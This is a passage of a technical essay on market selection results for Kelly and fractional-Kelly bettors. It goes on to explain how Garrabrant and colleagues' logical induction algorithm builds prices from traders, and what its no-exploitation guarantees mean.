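Bottazzi and Dindo also show that such rules may have no overall ranking. Suppose a third trader, also a Kelly bettor, believes the chance of heads is 0.3. This trader drives out the cautious trader, who believes it is 0.25. The Kelly bettor who believes it is 0.65 drives out the third trader but still cannot drive out the cautious one. When all three compete, their wealth fluctuates without end. If they were all Kelly bettors, we could rank them in advance by relative entropy.

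None of these traders is a Kelly bettor with correct beliefs. If one were, the logarithm of that trader's share would rise each round by an expected amount equal to the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the price. As in the bound for Kelly markets, the trader's starting share limits the total of these rises, so the price must converge to the truth, whatever rules the others follow. The correct trader may not end up with all the money, though, because a trader who always bets in proportion to current prices keeps a constant share.

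### Betting on expected payoffs

Without Arrow securities, a trader cannot bet directly on each state. *Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies* (Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues, 2002) models a market with any number of assets, possibly too few to cover every outcome. Investors reinvest everything and may change their portfolios in response to past events and prices. The probabilities of tomorrow's states depend on today's state.

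The rule divides wealth among the assets in proportion to each one's expected share of the market's total payout. Suppose asset A provides three quarters of the payout if it rains, half if it is cloudy and a quarter if it is dry, and asset B provides the rest. If the probabilities of these states are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A's expected share is 0.575, so the rule puts 57.5 percent of wealth in A and 42.5 percent in B, whatever their prices. When the assets are Arrow securities, one for each state, this is the Kelly rule with correct beliefs.

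The argument about the price's relative entropy also applies here. Let a be the vector of fractions of wealth that the rule assigns to the assets, and let m be the vector of fractions that all investors together spend on them. Because the logarithm is concave, the expected rise in the log of the investor's share is at least D(a, m). This rise is never negative. Because the assets in this model are not redundant, any difference between a and m affects the investor's return, so the expected rise is zero only if a and m are equal.

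If a and m are equal, the investor holds the market portfolio, which contains the same fraction of every asset's supply, and neither gains nor loses share. Amir and colleagues prove that an investor who follows the expected-payoff rule takes over the market at an exponential rate if and only if their portfolio differs clearly from the market portfolio on a positive fraction of days. Their proof requires every investor to keep some minimum fraction of their wealth in each asset.

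This market can be missing as many possible bets as the one in which the over-optimist won. But everyone reinvests everything, so an investor with correct beliefs cannot fall behind by saving too little. The rule also requires less of an investor than full planning does. The investor needs the correct expected payoffs, but does not have to predict future prices or know what other investors believe.

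## Prices when no trader is right or traders are very many

A reasoner with limited computing power often lacks the true model, so all of its traders may be wrong. For example, one may overestimate the chance of rain and another underestimate it. A market of such traders can be accurate only by combining their opinions, and its accuracy depends on how much of their wealth they stake on those opinions.

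### What full Kelly betting throws away

A market of Kelly bettors can settle on one trader's belief even when a mixture of beliefs would be exactly right, just as a Bayesian can when the truth is not among the models considered. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and two Kelly bettors believe the chance is 0.3 and 0.8. If the first held 40 percent of the wealth and the second 60 percent, the price of heads would be exactly 0.6. But the second trader's belief is closer to the truth in relative entropy (0.105 against 0.192), so that trader eventually holds almost all the wealth. If the two start with equal wealth, the price opens at 0.55 and moves to 0.8 in the long run, which is further from the truth.

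When two traders tie, as in the earlier example where they believe 0.4 and 0.6 and the coin is fair, both stay in the market, but this doesn't make the price accurate. Each head multiplies the ratio of the 0.6 trader's wealth to the 0.4 trader's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5, so the logarithm of the ratio is a random walk. If the traders start with equal wealth, the price is 0.5 only when heads and tails have come up equally often. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 94 percent chance that the price is within 0.01 of 0.4 or 0.6, and only about a 2 percent chance that it is between 0.45 and 0.55.

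Averaging the prices over time doesn't fix this, because in a random walk one side tends to lead for long stretches. There is about a 40 percent chance that the same trader is richer for at least nine tenths of the 10,000 tosses. The market also cannot have a lower cumulative log loss than its best trader, so if the two survivors each lose 0.020 per toss, the market does too.

### Betting a fraction of the Kelly amount

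Many gamblers bet less than the Kelly amount. A fractional Kelly bettor always stakes a fixed fraction c of what a Kelly bettor with the same belief would stake. If the belief is p and the price of heads is a lower m, the stake as a fraction of wealth is

c × (p − m)/(1 − m) = (p′ − m)/(1 − m), where p′ = cp + (1 − c)m.

The right-hand side is the full Kelly bet of a trader who believes p′. Betting less therefore has the same effect as moving one's belief toward the price and betting in full, and c measures how much the trader trusts their own opinion over the market's.

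If everyone uses the same c, the price is still the wealth-weighted average of the original beliefs, but wealth moves more slowly. After each toss,

new share = (1 − c) × old share + c × (new share under full Kelly betting).

Full Kelly betting would give the shares that follow from Bayes' rule, so the market moves only a fraction c of the way to those shares. The whole market therefore updates slowly, in the same way as the single trader Massari studied.

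Betting on a mix of one's own belief and the price can let both traders survive. Suppose again that the traders believe 0.3 and 0.8 and the true chance is 0.6, and that each gives their own belief a weight c of 0.2. When the second trader has nearly all the wealth, the price is near 0.8, and the first trader bets as if they believed 0.7. That is closer to the truth than 0.8, so the first trader gains. When the first trader is rich, the price is near 0.3, and the second trader gains by betting as if they believed 0.4. The poor trader gains in both cases because the price moves their bets toward the other trader's belief, while the rich trader's bets barely change because the price is already close to their own belief. In this example, the less accurate trader survives with any c below about 0.85.

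Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014), in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulated this market with the same beliefs and true chance. They ran it for 100,000 rounds, averaged wealth and prices over the last 10,000, and repeated this 1,000 times. With full Kelly bets, only the 0.8 trader kept any wealth. With c at 0.01, both traders survived and the average price matched the true chance of 0.6. They then added a trader who believed 0.5, the most accurate of the three. All three survived at c = 0.01. As c rose, the 0.3 trader was the first to lose its wealth, and the price drifted from 0.6 toward 0.5.

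When traders maximized expected utility one round ahead, increasing their risk aversion produced the same pattern. The noise traders in the model of De Long and his coauthors survived by taking more risk than others, whereas these inaccurate traders survive by taking less.

A bet at the wrong price has a nonzero expected gain, so if two traders both hold wealth and neither gains or loses on average under the true probabilities, the price must equal the true chance. Kets and colleagues call this weak evidence about long-run prices, because wealth never stops moving. They conjectured that the average price approaches the truth as c shrinks to zero. Caution doesn't help when every trader errs in the same direction. If the true chance were 0.9, the trader who puts it at 0.8 would end up with all the wealth, whatever the value of c.

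### How wise the price becomes

The conjecture turned out to be right, but only in the limit. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, worked out when two fractional Kelly bettors both survive and how prices then behave. The price never settles. It keeps returning arbitrarily close to each trader's belief, although with a small c it may take an extremely long time to do so. If the beliefs are a and b, their formulas for the price after heads and after tails combine into

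change in price = c × g × (outcome − m), where g = (m − a)(b − m) / ( m(1 − m) ),

and the outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The price moves a little toward each result, much as a running average does. So two traders who never learn anything can together track how often the coin lands heads.

The formula also explains why the average price is slightly off. The price's rises and falls cancel in the long run, so the average of g × (0.6 − m) is zero, but g varies with the price. With beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8, g is about 0.25 at a price of 0.6 and 0.19 at 0.7, so the price returns more slowly from high values and spends more time there. Bottazzi and Giachini reran the experiment at c = 0.01 with a million runs and found a bias toward the more accurate trader's belief for most of the true probabilities they tried. They think the original study missed it because successive prices are strongly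 correlated, which made its confidence intervals too wide. With a true chance of 0.6, the bias is less than 0.001 at c = 0.01 but much larger at c = 0.25 or 0.5.

They regard those larger values as more realistic. A c of 0.01 would correspond to a γ of roughly 75 to 120, and in a well-known experiment at most 6 percent of people showed a γ above 1.37. This objection doesn't apply to a designed reasoner, because someone who programs the traders can choose any c. But a smaller c makes the price adjust more slowly. At c = 0.01, the price in this example typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.017, and it takes about 280 tosses to close half of any larger gap. Cutting c to 0.001 reduces the typical error to about 0.005 but increases the number of tosses to about 2,800.

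The bound for Kelly markets weakens too. Each round multiplies trader i's share by (1 − c) + c × pᵢ/m, taking the probability and price of whatever occurred. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of this factor is at least c × log(pᵢ/m). Adding up the rounds gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + (1/c) × log(1 / initial share).

With two equally rich traders, the market can trail the better one by at most 0.7 log units under full Kelly betting, 3.5 at c = 0.2, and 69 at c = 0.01. These limits are constant, so over a long enough run even a market of very cautious traders does about as well as its best trader, and it may do better.

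Whether the price is more accurate than the individual traders' beliefs can depend on how we measure error. In one of Bottazzi and Giachini's examples, the true chance is 0.2, the beliefs are 0.1 and 0.32, and c is 0.96. Both traders survive, and the average price is 0.319, which is further from 0.2 than the first trader's belief. By relative entropy, though, 0.32 is the better belief, and they prove that whenever both traders survive, the average price has a lower relative entropy than either belief.

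Copying the last price also differs from fractional Kelly betting, in which a trader always gives some weight to their own belief. Suppose a trader starts with the correct belief of 0.6 but replaces it with the last price from the second round on, while the other trader always believes 0.8. Every new price is then an average of the last price and 0.8, so the price can only rise. It can stop short of 0.8 if the other trader starts with very little money and loses nearly all of it first, contrary to Bottazzi and Giachini's conclusion that the price goes all the way to 0.8.

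### When leaning on the consensus helps

In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, Dindo and Massari (2020) asked the same question about traders who plan ahead, choose how much to save, and all have the same discount factor. Each day, a trader's belief is α times a fixed opinion plus 1 − α times a market consensus. With logarithmic utility and a constant total supply of fruit, the consensus is the price, and α corresponds to c. For other preferences, they calculate the consensus by weighting each trader's belief by the inverse of that trader's marginal utility.

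The argument starts from the fact that, in the long run, no trader forecasts better than the consensus and any trader who survives forecasts equally well. Some survivors may use a forecast that blends the consensus with a fixed opinion. Because relative entropy is convex, the blend's average error is at most the weighted average of the errors of the consensus and the opinion. The blend is exactly as accurate as the consensus, so both must be at least as accurate as the fixed opinion, and strictly more accurate if the consensus often differs from it.

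In a market of two traders, the consensus beats every fixed opinion only if both traders give it some weight. The trader with the better opinion can give it very little, but the other must give it enough to forecast better than the first whenever the first sets the price. Suppose the coin is fair and the opinions are 0.4 and 0.7. With α at 0.2, the second trader's belief at a price of 0.4 is 0.46, which is closer to 0.5, so the first trader cannot take over. The same is true for any α below two thirds.

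An earlier version of the paper, Dindo and Massari (2019), shows what happens when either condition fails. If the second trader's α is 0.9, their belief at a price of 0.4 is 0.67. The second trader vanishes, and the price settles at 0.4. If instead the first trader ignores the consensus while the second keeps an α of 0.2, both survive and the price moves around the truth. But prices are still no more accurate, on average, than a constant 0.4, because the first trader always forecasts 0.4 and any survivor does exactly as well as the consensus.

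If some traders' opinions surround the truth, the consensus approaches the truth as those traders' α shrinks to zero, whatever other traders believe. Dindo and Massari call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the market becomes accurate when traders believe that it is. Traders must still give their own opinions some weight, because if every α were zero, they would accept any price as correct.

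Caution about risk can improve prices further. If γ is above 1 and traders disagree, the prices of a day's Arrow securities sum to less than the discount factor. The price of a whole history stays within a constant factor of its discounted probability under the consensus. Scaling each day's prices up to sum to one therefore gives more probability to what happened. In the case where the first trader ignored the consensus, a γ of 2 is enough to make the scaled prices more accurate than 0.4. The effect reverses when γ is below 1.

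Cautious betting cannot improve on a trader who knows the truth or learns it, as a no-regret learner does by tracking the coin's frequency. It is useful when the pool has no such trader.

### Luck in very large markets

With enough traders, somebody's wrong belief will happen to fit whatever occurs. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, studied this with an urn that starts with one red ball and one white one. Each day someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color. An informed group sees the contents before every draw and so knows the true chance of red. The other group contains one trader for every number between 0 and 1, each of whom believes that the chance of red is fixed at that number. They are all wrong, because the chance changes with every draw. All traders have the same discount factor and γ.

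If γ is below 1, the informed group vanishes.

After t draws with k red, the true chance of red is (k + 1)/(t + 2). That is also the forecast of trader X, who learned a coin's bias from a uniform prior, and it carries the same cost of about ½ log t compared with the best fixed chance in hindsight. Let M be the probability that the best-fitting fixed trader gave to the draws so far. The informed traders gave them a probability of roughly M/√t. Each trader's consumption is proportional to the probability they gave, raised to the power 1/γ, so the informed group consumes an amount proportional to (M/√t)^(1/γ). In the other group, only traders within about 1/√t of the observed frequency still matter, and together they consume an amount proportional to M^(1/γ)/√t. Dividing the two gives

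informed consumption / other consumption ≈ a constant × t^(½ − 1/(2γ)).

The exponent is negative when γ is below 1, zero when γ is 1, and positive when γ is above 1. If γ is 0.5 and the groups start with equal consumption, the informed group consumes less than 2 percent as much as the others after 10,000 draws.

The theorem that favored accurate traders relied on a limit to how much anyone could consume. Here each trader starts with an infinitesimal amount of wealth, so a lucky trader's wealth can grow without limit relative to that start, as if in a growing economy. A low γ helps because traders who have one save more when they think the market has good bets, like the bold trader in the earlier coin example.

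Prices still become accurate because, as the urn fills up, one more ball hardly changes the contents, and the true chance settles near the frequency that the lucky traders believed in from the beginning. Survival, accurate beliefs and accurate prices therefore need not occur together. Here the price is right even though the traders who knew the truth are gone and those who remain had no good reason for their beliefs. In the fair-coin tie, both traders survived, but the price was almost always wrong.

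If the traders are Kelly bettors and the second group's wealth is spread evenly at the start, that group's wealth-weighted average belief equals the true chance at every draw, although every member is wrong. The two groups then keep equal shares of wealth forever.

Massari shows that accurate traders can vanish in this way only if there is a continuum of beliefs, γ is at most 1 for some group, and the true process behaves as if its parameters were drawn at random from a continuous range. For an ordinary coin with a fixed bias, traders who know the bias survive. His general proof that prices become accurate assumes that some group with positive initial wealth has correct beliefs, even if that group later vanishes. The proof therefore doesn't cover a reasoner whose rules are all wrong, unless those rules happen to surround the truth, as the urn traders' beliefs do.

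A weaker version of the effect occurs in finite markets. Suppose the true bias is drawn at random from 1,000 possible values. One group of traders knows only this and updates by Bayes' rule. A second group starts with the same total wealth, but each of its traders is certain of a different bias. With γ at 0.5, the first group never vanishes, but in the long run it consumes only a thousandth as much as the second. If all the traders were Kelly bettors, the first group would keep half the wealth. Luck in Massari's strict sense requires uncountably many traders, because when the bias is drawn at random from a continuous range, a countable pool of traders, such as the infinite pool in logical induction, has zero probability of including one who believes in exactly that bias.

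## How logical induction builds beliefs from traders

The coin traders had to give a probability to every outcome, and each toss settled their bets before the next one. Neither is possible in arithmetic, so Garrabrant and colleagues drop both requirements. Their traders do not need beliefs about everything, and one can bet after noticing only that two sentences with the same meaning have different prices. Garrabrant and colleagues value open bets by their payout in each situation consistent with the theorems proved so far.

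### Theorems, worlds and traders

The reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the prices every day. It buys and sells at the same price. In the version that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many sentences have a nonzero price on any given day.

The theorems come from a deductive process, a program that outputs a growing list of sentences. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters. This process is slow, and a good reasoner should assign high prices to theorems well before they appear on the list.

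A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes all the theorems listed so far true and obeys propositional logic, the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". A plausible world can be mathematically impossible. For example, until the process lists "1+1=2", some plausible worlds make that sentence false, but no plausible world makes a sentence and its negation both true. A computer can use a truth table to check whether any finite set of sentences meets this weak standard, but no program can decide in general whether a set of sentences is consistent with arithmetic.

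This is close to Hacking's proposal to count only the possibilities a person has not yet ruled out. It is stricter in one respect, because Peirce's law follows from propositional logic alone and so is true in every plausible world from the first day. A reasoner who prices it at 70 cents, like the student in the earlier example, loses money at once. The theory allows such losses as long as they stay bounded.

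Each day, a trader produces a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy, given all prices up to and including today's. A negative number means selling. The formula may combine prices and fixed numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and dividing by values no less than 1. These operations are continuous, so a tiny change in prices changes the number of shares only slightly. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write its formula for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

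For example, one trader compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation. It buys shares of the cheaper one and sells the same number of the other, with the number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth for 5. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the trader gains a cent without using the sentence's meaning.

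### What counts as exploitation

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a share of "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, a share of "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence and sells three of the second and one of the third, for a net cost of $2.47. If the process has not yet listed any relevant theorem, the trader gains $1.53 in the best plausible world and loses $6.47 in the worst. Once the process lists "1+1=2", the worst case becomes a gain of 53 cents, because the theorem eliminates the worlds in which the trader lost money.

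A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all worlds plausible on each day, its worth has a fixed lower limit but no upper limit. The trader then risks only a limited loss for a chance at unlimited gains.

In the paper's simplest example, the price of "1+1=2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10, then by day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that are worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 10 on, every share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $50 ahead on day 100. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit and it could never have lost more than $4.50.

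A trader can also exploit the market with sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the trader can keep buying at these prices, its net worth can grow without limit, even though neither bet ever pays out.

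A trader can exploit the market without being certain to gain. Suppose the price of a sentence falls toward zero even though the axioms do not refute it. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, and so on, spending no more than a dollar in total. The sentence always remains true in some plausible worlds, and in those the trader's worth grows without limit. By the definition, this trader exploits the market even if its shares never pay out.

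A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits. Such traders may still make money, but not unlimited money at limited risk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes this result as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information. Here the available information is whatever a polynomial-time program can work out.

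### Prices that leave nothing to gain

The existence proof is an algorithm with three parts, and the first, MarketMaker, sets prices against a single trader. Its basic idea is older. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, considered a forecaster who gives probabilities for a series of yes-or-no events while a gambler bets against them. Before each forecast, the gambler announces a continuous function S(p), the number of shares they will buy at each price p. The forecaster then has a simple defense:

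- If S(p) is zero at some price, post that price, and the gambler will not bet.
- If S(p) is positive everywhere, post a price of 1, since nobody can profit from a share that costs a dollar.
- If S(p) is negative everywhere, post a price of 0, since nobody can profit from selling a share for nothing.

A continuous function that is never zero cannot change sign, so these are the only cases. The gambler's money therefore never grows, whatever happens. *Predictions as statements and decisions* credits Akimichi Takemura with first proving a version of this in 2004. In *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues extended it to events with more than two outcomes.

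The result uses a method for catching bad forecasts to make good ones. For example, a gambler can get rich betting against a forecaster whose "70 percent" events happen half the time, so a forecaster who defends against that gambler avoids this mistake. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer built such a forecaster and tried it on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost the same as those of Laplace's rule, which the Bayesian learner with a uniform prior followed in the earlier coin examples. When the zeros began, its forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule still gives a probability of about 0.25 for a one after all 1,000 zeros.

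MarketMaker has to do the same for many sentences at once, and the trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of the others. Garrabrant and colleagues define a rule for adjusting prices:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of φ shares the trader would buy at the old prices,

cut off at 0 and 1. Adding a number of shares to a price has no economic meaning, but the rule is continuous and always produces another list of prices between 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, some list of prices must therefore stay the same under the rule. At those prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it for a full dollar or sells it for nothing. None of these can make a profit in any world.

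The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so MarketMaker searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trade on day n gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. It can check each list because the trade involves finitely many sentences, which have finitely many combinations of truth values. The daily limits are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the trader can never gain a full dollar in total.

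If the single trader combines the orders of several others, the price is a compromise between them. Suppose A buys 2 × (0.8 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, and B buys 0.2 − p. Their combined order is 1.8 − 3p, which is zero at a price of 0.6. At that price A buys 0.4 shares and B sells 0.4, so they in effect trade with each other and the reasoner takes on no risk. If A could afford only half its order, the price would be 0.5.

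MarketMaker sets prices without using the deductive process, and its guarantee holds even in worlds that the theorems have ruled out. Theorems affect the prices through the traders, which may search for proofs themselves, and through each trader's budget limit.

### Why orders must be continuous

A trader betting on the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" would always win if it could buy a share at any price below 50 cents and sell one at any other price. At 49 cents, the sentence is true and the share pays $1, so the trader gains 51 cents. At 50 cents, the sentence is false, so the trader owes nothing on the share it sold and keeps the 50 cents.

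A continuous trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling. It might buy a full share at 49 cents, buy less and less as the price rises, and sell a full share only at 51 cents. At some price in between, it does not trade, and the reasoner can post that price. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this restriction to seeing prices with limited precision.

Other traders in the pool switch over a narrower range, so the reasoner has to price such sentences more and more carefully. Over a sequence of these sentences, one for each day, a logical inductor's prices approach 50 cents. If the sentences refer to 80 cents instead, the prices approach 80 cents, and traders cannot tell whether the price will fall above or below that threshold.

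The statistician Philip Dawid posed a similar puzzle for defensive forecasting. An opponent makes an event happen exactly when the forecast probability is below 0.5, so every forecast is on the wrong side. Vovk and colleagues point out that a defensive forecaster's probabilities then approach 0.5, and nobody who reads them with finite precision can detect the error. If gamblers may place discontinuous bets, the forecaster can choose forecasts at random instead. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derived this randomized method from the continuous one by smoothing the gambler's bets.

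### Keeping traders within a budget

MarketMaker handles one trader, but the criterion applies to all efficient traders, including reckless ones. If the algorithm added up their orders, one trader's losses could offset another's gains, so the combined trader might break even while one of its members exploited the market.

The second part of the algorithm, Budgeter, takes a trader and a budget of b dollars and limits the trader's losses to b in every plausible world. Let w be the trader's worth so far in some plausible world, and let L be what today's trade would lose there. The trader has b + w left to lose in that world, so Budgeter multiplies the whole trade by

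1 / max( 1, L / (b + w) ),

using whichever plausible world gives the smallest result.

Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 is 0.4 behind in some plausible world, and today's trade would lose another 1.2 there. The trader has only 0.6 left to lose, so the factor is 0.6/1.2, or one half. If no other world requires a larger cut, Budgeter halves the trade, leaving the trader exactly 1 behind in the bad world.

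Budgeter also blocks all of the trader's trades from the next day on. It does this whenever the original trades, before any scaling, would have used up the budget in a world that was plausible at the time, and here they would have lost 1.6 in total. The block stays in place even if a theorem rules out that world the next morning and the trader turns out to have been right.

This strict rule doesn't invalidate the proof, because the algorithm includes many copies of each trader with different budgets. In the example, the copy with a budget of 2 has 1.6 left to lose, so it makes the full trade and continues trading. If a trader's possible losses are limited, Budgeter never interferes with the copies whose budgets are larger than that limit.

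### One firm for all traders

The third part, TradingFirm, combines all efficient traders into one. This requires a list of them, but no general method can tell whether a given program always runs in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore pair every program with every polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid order by then, it makes no trade that day. The resulting list contains all the efficient traders and no others.

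Trader k starts trading on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. Each has a copy for every whole-number budget b. The firm's order is the weighted sum

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × (order of trader k with budget b).

There are infinitely many budgets, but on a given day all sufficiently large ones leave the trader's order unchanged, so the algorithm can add up the copies of the trader with those budgets in one step.

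The weights limit the firm's total losses. A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars before weighting, so all the copies of the first trader together can cost the firm at most $1, those of the second 50 cents, those of the third 25 cents, and so on. The firm can therefore never be more than $2 behind in any plausible world. The weights also reduce a trader's influence as its possible losses grow. Once trader k has been m dollars behind in some plausible world, only its copies with budgets above m still trade, and their combined weight is 2^(−k−m), which halves with each further dollar of possible loss.

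Each day, TradingFirm outputs its order as a function of the day's prices, and MarketMaker finds prices at which that order gains almost nothing. Those prices are the reasoner's beliefs for the day.

Suppose that some efficient trader exploits these prices. It is number k on the list, and its losses always stay below some whole number b. Starting on day k instead of day 1 changes its worth only by a limited amount, which a larger b can cover if necessary. Budgeter then leaves its copy with budget b alone. The firm holds this copy with a weight of 2^(−k−b), and the other copies can lose at most $2 between them, so in every plausible world

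worth of the firm ≥ 2^(−k−b) × (worth of the trader) − 2.

If the trader's worth had no upper limit, neither would the firm's. But MarketMaker always keeps the firm's worth below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the prices.

Combining the two bounds also shows that a trader's worth stays below 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose the trader who buys "1+1=2" every day is third on the list. Its losses stay below $5, so its worth must stay below $768. At a steady price of 50 cents, it would reach $768 after 1,536 purchases, so the price must change before then. For the hundredth trader on the list, even with a budget of only $1, the limit is about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars. A pattern that only this trader exploits could therefore go uncorrected for an extremely long time.

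In a Kelly market, wealth follows Bayes' rule, but no simple rule describes how a logical inductor's prices change from day to day. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, concede that its way of updating beliefs is "not very transparent." They prove most of their results about the prices from the logical induction criterion. Each proof describes a trader that would exploit any market lacking the property to be proved.

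### Why prices settle down

One such property is convergence, which means that the price of every sentence approaches a limit. Suppose instead that the price of some sentence falls below 40 cents and rises above 60 cents infinitely often. A trader could repeatedly buy a share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents each time.

This plan has to meet two requirements. First, the orders must change continuously with the price, so the trader buys gradually as the price falls from 45 cents to 40 and sells everything gradually as it rises from 55 to 60. It still gains at least 10 cents on each full cycle. Second, the trader's possible losses must be limited. A trader who bought 10 shares in the first cycle, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third would profit every time, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader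 in the proof therefore never holds more than one share. It is never more than 50 cents behind, and its gains grow without limit.

The trader does not have to predict when the price will turn or whether the sentence is true. The pool contains a trader like this for every sentence and every pair of price levels, so no price can keep swinging between two levels forever.

Similar arguments show that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If the price of a theorem approached 90 cents, a trader could gain about 10 cents a day once the process had listed the theorem. If two sentences cannot both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" must equal the sum of their limiting prices, since otherwise a trader could profit by buying the cheaper side and selling the other. So the reasoner meets the demands that were too strict for the logic student, but only after infinitely many days.

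### Believing theorems before their proofs

Logical inductors can learn to recognize theorems long before the deductive process lists them. Getting theorems right only in the limit is easy, since a reasoner could price every sentence at zero until the process lists it and then raise the price to a dollar.

Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. For each particular n, they do prove "On input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", because running the program and writing down each step gives a proof. These sentences are easy to generate, but their proofs may be very long. Say the deductive process lists the first sentence on day 1, the second on day 10, the third on day 100, and so on. By the provability induction theorem, a logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n still approaches one dollar as n grows. The same holds for any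 sequence of theorems that a polynomial-time program can generate, however long the proofs are.

To see why, suppose that the price of the nth sentence on day n is below 90 cents infinitely often. A trader buys a share the first time this happens, waits until the process lists that sentence, and then buys the next share priced below 90 cents. It gains at least 10 cents on each share and never has more than 90 cents at risk. Its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market, but a logical inductor can't be exploited. So the price is below 90 cents on only finitely many days, and the same argument works for 99 cents or any other level below a dollar.

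As before, the full proof replaces the sudden purchase with a gradual one. The trader must also limit the time it takes to check whether its sentence is on the list yet, so on day n it uses at most about n² steps. It may detect a theorem late, but this only delays its next purchase.

The trader in this proof can be very slow. If it buys the fifth sentence on day 5, it has to wait until day 10,000 for the proof. The next sentence it buys is at least number 10,000, whose proof arrives on a day whose number has at least 10,000 digits. These delays don't matter under the definition of exploitation, which requires only that the gains eventually pass every limit. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a cleverer trader could profit much faster, but the theorem sets no date by which the prices must be right.

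"Logical Induction" compares the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to trust the next one, even if its proof was beyond him. Logical inductors learn to trust a program that generates theorems in much the same way.

Provability induction is a special case of a theorem that also covers sequences in which only some of the sentences are true. Suppose that a tenth of the sentences are true and that no efficient method, even one with access to the reasoner's prices, can pick out a group in which the fraction is different. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches 10 cents, because otherwise a trader could profit on average by buying below that price or selling above it. If the digits of π are unpredictable in this sense, the reasoner learns to give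 "the nth digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 10 percent when n is large. This holds only in the long run, so it does not determine the price of the sentence about the 87,653rd digit.

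## What survival means for logical induction's traders

Economists ask which traders end up with the wealth. The main theorem about logical inductors is that no efficient trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk. This is closer to the economists' question than it sounds, because the algorithm that produces the prices in effect keeps an account for every trader, and the total in those accounts has an upper limit, much as wealth shares in a Kelly market cannot add up to more than one.

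### Less than three dollars in all

The algorithm multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b), which limits the firm's total losses to $2. We can think of that $2 as the traders' starting money. Each copy then has b × 2^(−k−b) dollars, and each trader has 2^(1−k) dollars across all its copies. The first trader's copies with budgets of 1, 2 and 3 start with 25, 25 and about 19 cents.

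A copy's wealth in a plausible world is its starting money plus its scaled gains or losses in that world. Budgeter keeps every copy's wealth from falling below zero, and MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain below $1. So in every plausible world, on every day,

combined wealth = 2 + gain of the firm < 3.

Since no account is negative, each one must also be below $3. Undoing the scaling shows that trader k with budget b gains less than

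3 × 2^(k+b) − b

dollars, slightly less than the limit derived earlier. These accounts rearrange lemmas that Garrabrant and colleagues prove about the three parts of the algorithm in order to show that no efficient trader exploits the prices.

In a Kelly market, a trader's log wealth can grow by at most log(1/initial share), because no share can exceed one. In logical induction, total wealth can rise from $2 to almost $3, which adds log 1.5, or about 0.4, to the limit. For trader 20 with a budget of $1, the limit is 15.7, compared with 15.2 for a Kelly bettor with the same initial share.

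But a limit on wealth constrains prices less in logical induction than it does among Kelly bettors. A Kelly bettor's log wealth grows by exactly the amount by which the market's log loss exceeds its own, so limiting that growth also limits how inaccurate the prices can be. In logical induction, a trader's profit also depends on how much it stakes. Suppose the market keeps offering true sentences at 50 cents, and each settles before the next appears. If trader 20, with its $1 budget, buys one share each time, it can do so about 12.6 million times before reaching its limit. If a trader in the same position instead stakes half its wealth each time, its wealth grows by half with every purchase, so the price has to improve before the 39th purchase.

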